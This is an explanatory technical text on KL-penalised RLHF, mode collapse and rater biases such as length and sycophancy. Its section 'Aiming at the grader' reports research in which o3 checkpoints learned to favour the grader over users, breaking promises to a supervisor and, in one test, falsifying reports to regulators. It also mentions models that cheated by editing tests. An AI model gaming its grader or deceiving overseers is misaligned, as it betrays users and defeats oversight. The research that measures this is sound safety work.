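Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 under the reference model and rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0. At β = 0.1, the second answer's extra 0.1 of reward multiplies its weight by e, or about 2.72, relative to the others. The weights are then 0.50, 0.82 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum, 1.52, gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. The last column of the table gives the effective number of answers, which is the Vendi score if the three have nothing in common.

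| β | First | Second | Third | Average reward | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.05 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00003 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average reward by less than 0.05 and removes nearly all the variety. In the standard kind of reward model, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers means a judge would prefer the better one about 52.5% of the time. So the objective can train a model to give one answer almost every time, even when judges barely prefer it.

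### Reward gaps and ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their case on the ratio between two answers in the target, where Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The relative probability of two answers changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the better answer's relative probability by about 22,000. Only the reward divided by β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a β reported without the scale of the rewards means very little.

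Korbak and colleagues derived the preservation of diversity from this same formula, and the two papers are mathematically consistent. When β is large or the rewards hardly differ, the target stays close to the reference model and keeps most of its variety. But if β is small and there is any spread among the highest rewards, the target is one answer or a small cluster of similar ones, so even a training algorithm that worked perfectly would cause collapse.

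When two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals one and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. In the example, the first and third answers keep their ratio of 2.5 to 1 in every row, even after both probabilities have become negligible. Lowering β therefore never makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. To become as likely as the first answer at β = 0.1, the third would need an extra reward of 0.1 × log 2.5, or about 0.09. MARA, the reward correction that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, relies on this condition for equal probability.

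Whether equal rewards cause a loss of diversity depends on the standard of comparison. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to have substantial probability, so they treat the bias inherited from the reference model as a failure. Dymetman considers the same case ideal. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed as β shrinks, and this is the closest distribution to the reference model among all those that are always correct. It preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, including any narrowness the reference model already had. If SFT has made one proof a thousand times more likely than another, that gap remains.

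Rewards of 0 and 1 also need much less pressure than graded ones. Dymetman calculates the β at which the target is correct 90% of the time. It is about 0.45 if the reference model is right half the time, and about 0.23 if it is right only 10% of the time. Going far below such values adds little accuracy, at least in the target, and does not reduce the variety among correct answers. With graded rewards, each further cut in β shifts probability from good answers to slightly better ones.

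The target of training with a KL penalty need not be narrow. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the target is a chosen mixture with two modes. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often, by exactly the amounts needed to produce that mixture. The same construction could in principle make human writing the target of RLHF. The reward for each text would have to be β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in human writing to its probability under the reference model, and nobody knows the first probability.

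### Turning the penalty round

Since forward KL punishes omissions so heavily, it seems natural to use it for the penalty, taking the samples from the reference model. The penalty is then β KL(π_ref ‖ π). Giving an answer slightly more probability now brings in its reward r(y), plus a saving of β π_ref(y)/π(y) on the penalty. At the optimum this total must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting probability between two answers would improve the objective. Calling the total c and solving for π(y) gives the formula that appears in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026):

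π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

The constant c is larger than the highest reward, and its value makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three answers above, the two penalties compare as follows:

| β | Direction of the penalty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 33% | 54% | 13% |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 32% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.01 | Reverse KL | under 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.01% |
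| 0.01 | Forward KL | 4.8% | 93.2% | 1.9% |

At β = 0.1 the direction of the KL penalty makes almost no difference. At β = 0.01 forward KL is much gentler, because an answer's probability falls in inverse proportion to its distance from c rather than exponentially. But the second answer still dominates, and at β = 0.001 it has 99.3% of the probability. The first and third answers keep their ratio of 2.5 to 1 under forward KL too.

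GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that neither direction of the KL penalty gives coverage by itself, and that β and the size of the reward gaps matter more. They explain that the usual intuition about forward KL being "mode covering" applies to a model that minimises forward KL to a target. A forward-KL penalty measures the distance to the reference model, and adding a reward to it creates a different target, which need not cover much.

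The direction of the KL penalty can still help in practice. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced reverse KL in RLVR with divergences that favour coverage, using samples from the initial model. On mathematics and database queries, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of at least one success in several attempts. The result is compatible with the arithmetic above. A forward-KL penalty rises without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero, and correct answers in these tasks all receive the same reward, so there are no small differences in reward among them to magnify.

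### Is every answer still possible?

One reply to GX-Chen and colleagues is that the target never rules out any answer. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* about a generator they train to write plausible mistakes, so that a second model can learn to catch them. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, multiplying that probability by an exponential, which is always positive, cannot make it zero. The target therefore has full support, meaning that every answer remains possible, and Juneja and colleagues conclude that the generator cannot collapse onto one answer or a few.

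The theorem is correct, but its conclusion makes almost no difference to users. At β = 0.01, the first answer in the example has a probability of about 1 in 13,000 and the third about 1 in 33,000. If a thousand users each asked for ten answers, about one of them would see an answer other than the second. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the distribution concentrates near the best-scoring answers as β approaches zero.

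Full support also doesn't distinguish a varied model from a collapsed one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that the final step of a language model gives every token a positive probability, and therefore every finite answer that the generation rules allow. Even a model that had written the same lighthouse story a million times in a row would have full support, with or without a KL penalty.

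What counts is the chance of seeing an answer in a realistic number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at 1 in 10,000, ten attempts succeed 0.1% of the time and a thousand attempts about 10% of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared ProRL, a small reasoning model whose RLVR recipe includes a KL penalty, with the model it started from. On a set of puzzles about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. Across all their benchmarks, a second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. It still solved 93% of the questions the starting model solved, so the loss was limited.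 However, these counts treat a question as solved if at least one answer is correct, so they would not show whether a model had lost many alternative solutions to questions it still solves.

ProRL also resets the reference model from time to time during training. If each reset makes the current model the new reference, the rewards accumulate, so two full rounds at a given β have the same target as one round at half that β. The effective penalty therefore weakens with every reset, even if β stays constant.

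Low probability also does harm during training, because the model must produce an answer before it can learn that the answer is good. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that, when training uses a stored set of answers from the reference model, a rare correct answer cannot be both almost certain in the target and findable with few samples. The formula for π* may give such an answer a high probability that the trained model never reaches, because the answer is never sampled and so never rewarded.

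### Collapse while learning

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the trouble in the course of learning. They reduce the problem to a model that picks from a fixed list of answers. Each answer i has an adjustable score zᵢ, and the scores determine the probabilities pᵢ. If training follows the gradient of the average reward r̄, the scores change at the rate

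dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The bracketed term measures how much better than average the answer is. The factor pᵢ appears because the model receives feedback on an answer only as often as it gives that answer. If two answers are equally good, the score of the more common one therefore rises faster, which makes it even more common.

Suppose two good answers, each with a reward of 1, start at 50% and 30%, and a bad one with a reward of 0 starts at 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so the scores of the good answers rise at rates of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Solving the equation for later times gives:

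| Bad answer | First good answer | Second good answer | Ratio of the good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 9.5 |

Under the target account, π* keeps the ratio of the good answers' probabilities at 1.7 for every β, because their rewards are equal. A drift to 3.8 or 9.5 must come from the path that training takes.

Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse as inevitable and say that it occurs even with KL regularisation, but their equation does not show this because it contains no KL term. With a penalty, the effective reward of an answer is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which falls as the answer becomes more likely. At π* this quantity has the same value, β log Z, for every answer, so the scores stop changing. In this simplified setting, a penalised model that trained for long enough would return to the ratio of 1.7. Sinha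 and colleagues also write that the likelier answer gains probability over the other even when rewards are equal. That holds for the two good answers above only while a worse answer still has some probability. If all the rewards are equal, the bracket is zero for every answer and nothing changes, apart from random variation in sampling.

Their experiments suggest that the drift still matters. In one, a program moved through a grid towards either of two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained it with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each attempt against others in its group, and added a bonus for unpredictable choices. The program found both endpoints early on, but by the end nearly every attempt went to the one with 35 paths. If it had taken all 42 paths equally often, only 83% of attempts would have ended there. Sinha and colleagues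 propose dividing each reward by the answer's probability to cancel the factor pᵢ, which they call inverse probability scaling.

### Telling the explanations apart

A third account starts from the limits of the network. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL's tendency to match part of a target and neglect the rest. They fixed the target as the base model with its incorrect answers removed, then varied only the divergence that training minimised. The models wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. Training with divergences close to forward KL produced the model that proved the most theorems in 256 attempts, while divergences close to reverse KL gave the highest accuracy on a single attempt. Because the target stayed the same, it cannot explain this difference.

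Dymetman shows the mechanism in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes sequences of three symbols, which are valid if the first symbol matches the last. It has access only to the middle symbol when choosing the last, so it cannot represent all nine valid sequences in their proper proportions. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. Training the same model with forward KL kept it much closer to the target, but only 39% of its output was valid. With either divergence, a network this limited had to trade variety against accuracy.

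Real chat models are far more capable than that, and how closely they can match their targets is an open question. But a developer can check whether a particular run has reached π* by sampling several answers to one prompt and computing r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for each, which requires only the reward and the two models' probabilities. If the values are about equal and the answers are still too similar, the target itself is narrow, and the developer can look for the cause in the rewards, the reference model or β. If common answers have much lower values than rare ones, the model is more concentrated than the target, and the problem is in the training or the network. The check covers only the sampled answers.

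Many runs never get close to π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work that applied RLHF to language models used a controller that raised β when the KL divergence exceeded a chosen budget and lowered β when the divergence fell short. In such a run, the budget is a better guide to the finished model than any single value of β.

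Some developers of reasoning models now set β to zero. This removes π*, and all models that always answer correctly then score equally, which is the case that Sinha and colleagues' equation describes best. Even with a penalty, the order of training can matter. Dymetman gave the three-symbol model full view of the sequence, so that it could represent the target, but training at a very small β from the start still made it collapse. Early training pushed it towards valid sequences so strongly that it settled on one before it could spread across them. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β avoided much of the collapse.

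## What raters reward and how it shapes the model

Small differences in reward can remove most of a model's variety. Training amplifies differences that reflect how useful an answer is, but also those that reflect tastes many raters share, such as a liking for familiar phrasing, long answers or agreement with the user.

### Familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers favour the more typical one even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before, and that they tend to take text that is easy to process for true text. As a measure of typicality, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives an answer, since base models learn to predict ordinary writing. They then model the reward as

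r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters judge usefulness alone.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and fitted a logistic regression that predicts which answer raters found more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both large base models. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the more typical answer's odds of being rated more helpful by about 1.4 to 1.5.

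Equally correct answers may not be equally useful. A clearer or better organised answer may be both more typical and more helpful, so part of α may measure raters' good judgement. The regression also leaves out length, which could affect both typicality and the ratings. In four other preference datasets, the more typical answer was chosen 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but those comparisons did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

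The effect on training follows from the target distribution of KL-penalised training, which is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log π_ref(y))

The last factor is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Suppose three answers are equally useful and have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 under the reference model. With α at 0.5, the target depends on β as follows:

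| β | Exponent | First | Second | Third | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 1.0 |

When answers receive equal rewards, the KL penalty preserves the ratios between their probabilities. Typicality bias changes these ratios because it gives equally useful answers different rewards. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the third's grows from 2.5 to about 244.

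An exponent of 6 has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of one sixth. It makes each answer more typical of human text without making the answers as a group more human-like. Hashimoto and colleagues saw the same effect in headlines they sampled at a low temperature.

The table overstates the exponent for long answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α per token, but their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, such as a short name for a dog. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token gives an exponent of about 1.06 at β = 0.1, instead of 6.7. The bias can still be strong, because the total log-probabilities of long answers differ by much more than those of short ones. Two answers one standard deviation apart in the HelpSteer data differ in reward by about 0.35. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies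 the relative probability of the more typical answer by about 33.

A better reward model would not help, because a model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more preference data does not remove the bias either. The same paper finds no such one-sided effect in SFT, which can leave a model either less or more varied than its target. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes how the finished model is prompted and does not remove the bias from the training data.

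### Length and formatting

Raters also tend to choose longer answers. *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to Lambert's book, shows how two versions of Tülu 3 70B answered a question about what RLHF is. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The version with DPO added wrote an introduction, five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two answers similar. The second answer was longer and more structured even though the developers had used a form of DPO designed to control length.

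His explanation is that the average user on Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, often prefers a long, complete answer to a terse one, and length can suggest thoroughness to someone reading quickly. Training on the pooled choices of many raters then makes every answer longer, including those for people who wanted a short one.

Reward models pick up surface features other than length, which is the best known. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, and measures the share of an answer's words that repeat the question. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that a confident tone or complex language might sway raters even when they are judging specific errors, because people associate both with knowledge. If so, asking raters about facts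 instead of overall quality would not fully remove the bias.

This preference is partly justified, because a longer answer may contain a caveat or an example that the reader needs. To separate length from content, *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems in a more verbose style, averaging 477 words. An older reward model scored the verbose versions higher than the originals, but some of the best current ones scored them lower, which suggests that attempts to correct the bias had gone too far.

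### Correcting for length

The usual corrections for length bias adjust either benchmark scores or the reward. The benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench adjust a model's score for the length of its answers, so that a model can't win just by writing more. To correct the reward, a developer can subtract a fixed amount per token, estimate how strongly the reward depends on length and subtract that part, or build a reward model with separate components for length and quality.

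In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these reward changes on a small Llama chat model. They trained it with a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
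|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have concluded that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to correlations between the features that reward models score highly. Hedging adds words, and reward models tend to give confident answers high scores, so a model trained to be brief can recover reward by hedging less. They call this reward bias substitution. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which suggests that the penalty was the cause, at least for this model and reward model.

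They also tried a published method that fits a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and length and subtracts that curve from the reward. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a chat model's answer competes with other answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one.

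A correction can therefore pass a test on a fixed set of answers and fail once a chat model trains against it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set can reliably show whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence of this kind to show that it worked.

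### Which traits preference tuning amplified

PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models in 2023. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained models on those ratings and invited the same people back about two years later to try them. In all, 530 took part. Each held conversations with four models without knowing which was which:

- a small Llama chat model with only its maker's general preference tuning
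- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a personalised version, also trained with DPO, which learned a short numerical code for each participant
- a Llama model that received a description of the participant in its prompt

After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the general model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After full conversations, participants rated the personalised version 5.8 points above the general model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled version 4.3 points above. Most of the benefit therefore came from tastes that participants shared rather than from fitting the model to one person.

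A language model then scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. The first column below compares the two models tuned on PRISM with the other two. The second shows how much a participant's rating changes with each extra point on a trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Effect on rating (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: concrete, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.9 |
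| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking: acting as a friend, claiming shared experiences | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness: taking clear positions | −0.11 | no clear effect |

Specificity, which is plausibly part of helpfulness, had the largest effect on ratings. Tuning raised relationship-seeking the most, although participants rewarded it least of the three. Kirk, Liu and colleagues warn that flattery and simulated friendship may please people in a short session but harm them over months, for example through emotional dependence. Their experiment lasted under an hour on average and did not test this.

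Tuning also made answers longer. First responses averaged 306 characters from the general model, 262 from the prompted one and 355 from the two tuned ones, even though the models that supplied PRISM's answers were told to stay under 50 words. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose a response. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters over the general model would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The observed odds were 1.31 times those of the general model for the pooled version and 1.46 times for the personalised version. By this rough estimate, length could account for most of the pooled version's lead on the first response and more than half of the personalised version's.

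The full analysis supports the same conclusion. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues added length to their regressions, the pooled version's advantage shrank sharply, while the personalised version kept a significant lead on every measure. The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, so its short answers explain much of its poor result. But holding length constant can also remove a real benefit. If an answer is longer because it includes advice that fits the user's situation, the regression attributes some of that advice's usefulness to length. Measuring how much would require an experiment that varied length and content separately.

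Replacing people with a model judge would keep most of these biases and add another. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, hold the conversations and rank the models. It rewarded length, sycophancy and specificity about as much as people did, and relationship-seeking less. It also favored the model listed first in its input, ranking it best 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time. When people ranked the models, each position on the screen won between 23% and 29% of the time.

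### Human-like tone

If raters like friendliness, they might be expected to like a human manner too. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found the opposite. Their measure, HumT, asks whether a text is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said":

HumT(s) = log ( [P(He said s) + P(She said s)] / P(It said s) )

Here, s is the first 300 characters of the text, and the probabilities come from GPT-2, an early language model. "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it far more often than things do in GPT-2's training data, while computer code gets a negative score. Texts with high scores tend to use "I", other pronouns and warm language, and those with low scores tend to use long words and an analytical style.

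To validate HumT, four students judged whether each of 120 texts came from a human-like source. They largely agreed with one another, and the texts they called human-like had higher HumT scores. All four knew the project, so they may have shared its idea of what counts as human-like.

HumT measures only how human-like a text's tone is, so a contract would score low even though a lawyer wrote it. But tone overlaps with how closely a text resembles what people write. People's answers scored higher than chat models' answers to the same prompts, so lowering a model's score makes its replies less like people's.

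Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets. In every dataset, the preferred answers had a less human-like tone on average. The largest gap was in PRISM, where the ratio inside HumT's logarithm was about 4% lower for preferred answers. This difference is small, though many other things influence a rater's choice. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so that dataset doesn't show what human raters prefer. The main exception was greetings, where the preferred replies were slightly more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant.

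Cheng and colleagues used this preference to change a model's tone. They drew 500 pairs from PRISM, UltraFeedback and a set of public chatbot comparisons, choosing pairs in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on these pairs with DPO and called the method DumT. The tone of the model's answers to 3,565 new prompts became significantly less human-like. The tone of a control model, trained on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone, also became less human-like, but to a smaller degree, so ordinary preference data already push models somewhat away from a human tone.

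Cheng and colleagues report that DumT did not reduce performance. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score, overall accuracy rose from 65% to 70%, compared with 68% for the control. But accuracy fell sharply on some chat tests. On one easy set, it fell from 91% to 12%, far below chance, and to 22% for the control. Cheng and colleagues attribute the chat losses to the benchmark itself, because the chat answers marked as better often open with phrases such as "Sure, I can help with that!"

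Three raters per prompt also compared the DumT model with the original on 500 prompts where the two models' tones differed clearly. The majority preferred DumT on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that was not significant. The experiment shows that training can make a model's tone less human-like without a detectable loss of appeal, but it doesn't confirm that people prefer the result.

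The raters explained in their comments why they were divided. Those who chose DumT often found its answers less wordy and more informative, since it left out pleasantries and follow-up questions. Others objected to false feeling, including one who disliked the model implying that it was sorry because they thought an AI has no feelings. Those who preferred the original called it friendly, personable and engaging.

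These results are hard to reconcile with PRISM-X. The PRISM ratings showed the strongest preference against a human-like tone, yet models tuned on those ratings became more relationship-seeking, and the same people rewarded them for it. The findings may conflict because they measure different things. HumT scores the opening of an answer and depends heavily on pronouns and phrasing, while the PRISM-X scores describe behaviour over whole conversations, some of them about the participant's emotional wellbeing. A participant may dislike "Happy to help!" before a factual answer but welcome sympathy after describing a bad week. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

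### Aiming at the grader

A model can acquire all these biases without representing who is judging it, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A more capable model may also learn to infer what its grader rewards and act on that. Ordinary tests cannot detect this when the grader rewards what the user wants, because a model optimizing for the score then behaves exactly like one optimizing for usefulness.

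Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and style guides, which described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in a given style, their measure is

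gap = logit R(grader wants it, users do not) − logit R(users want it, grader does not)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model complying, so the models could not simply copy the behaviour. In other versions, the developer's leadership or European law took the users' place.

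The researchers applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other parties. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so training had not just made the model more responsive to the documents in general.

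In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap in log-odds |
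|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was honest in 91% of attempts when it believed honesty would score well. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have overestimated how reliably it keeps its promises. A second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some of those tasks than on others. A similar trend appeared in two other models, which another research group had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On a choice between two ways of writing code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

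In these experiments the grader was a program that scores code. A program is harder to sway with flattery than a reward model, but a model can still learn to put the program's score ahead of the user's wishes. Højmark and colleagues did not test conversation, but they suggest that a chat model may be most aware of what earns reward there, where it was trained. If so, it could favor the familiar, long or flattering answers that a reward model scores highly, even when it has evidence that the user wants something else.

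## Checking how much variety training removes

The formula for the target distribution and the tastes of raters are both reasons to expect a chat model to be repetitive, but researchers have to measure how much variety a real model loses and at which stage. For several years they got conflicting answers, partly because they were comparing different things.

### A fair comparison

To find out what one training stage did, a developer needs checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from just before and just after that stage. Comparing a chat model with another company's base model mixes the effect of post-training with differences in size and pretraining data. Shypula and colleagues compared only models that shared a base model, a size and a prompt. They also avoided pairing Meta's tuned Llama models with Tülu models built on the same base, because the two training recipes differ in several ways.

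The developer then draws many answers to each prompt. Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. drew 16, usually for 500 prompts per task, and Shypula et al. drew 32. Samples of this size represent common answers well but often miss rare ones. For example, if a model gives some answer 5% of the time, 44% of 16-answer samples will not contain it.

Both checkpoints should also use the same sampling settings, since a lower temperature reduces variety without any training. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded tokens outside the top 95% of probability. When they ran their base model at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0, its average SBERT diversity (the measure based on differences in meaning) was 0.37 instead of 0.32. Matched settings therefore isolate the effect of training but slightly understate the difference a user would notice between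 the two models.

Finally, the developer reports quality next to diversity, because a base model's failures also differ from one another.

### The dispute over the cause

The argument about which training stage reduces variety began with a mistake about how OpenAI had trained a model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described strangely uniform behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. For example, when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model settled on 97. The post's original title blamed RLHF, which OpenAI had not used to train that model.

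The author then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes the actual method as "similar but slightly different" and based on the same human feedback data. It turned out to be fine-tuning on highly rated samples, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The observations remained valid, but as evidence about this kind of fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

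A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the base model behind both. It measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one token. The RLHF model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. The post concluded that collapse was more common in the SFT model, and suggested that the KL penalty had prevented collapse in the RLHF model, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

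Four prompts are a small sample, and the post described its conclusion as "confident but not certain". A reader also objected to the measure. In that reader's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote the same greeting-card verse whatever the request, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topics and poetic forms. A model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story with a wedding, which next-token entropy would not reveal. One of the investigators replied that they had tried comparing embeddings instead, but gave up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart.

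Later work supports distinguishing next-token variety from the variety of finished outputs. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed models through a controlled series of training steps and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. The reader and the investigators could therefore both have been right.

Human raters' judgments shaped the training of both the "SFT" model and the "RLHF" model. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that raters had chosen, so their preferences could have narrowed its answers without any reinforcement learning. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, researchers needed models whose training they controlled or could inspect.

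### RLHF against SFT on one base model

Kirk and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They then applied RLHF to the SFT model, with β set to 0.05. They also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the effects of the two.

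The quality test used GPT-4 to compare each summary with a reference summary. It covered new Reddit posts and news articles, which none of the models had trained on. RLHF beat SFT on both, and best-of-16 beat RLHF. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts, so RLHF produced better summaries but didn't reduce the drop in quality when the material changed.

RLHF had a clearer advantage on a second task, following general instructions. Kirk and colleagues gave increasingly unfamiliar instructions to existing models trained in much the same way. On the hardest set, where each request contained several dependent steps, the RLHF model lost much less of its performance than the SFT model did. This matters for chat models because users often ask for things the developers did not anticipate.

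RLHF reduced variety. The RLHF model's 16 summaries of the same Reddit post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording (EAD) and in meaning (SBERT). The gap was much smaller between summaries of different posts. Best-of-16 was about as varied as SFT across posts, or more so, so selecting summaries by reward model score cannot alone explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts were more alike.

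The finding has limits that later citations often omit. The NLI measure, which counts contradictions and implications, showed no meaningful difference between the models. The diversity results also cover only summarisation. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful differences, and Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers.

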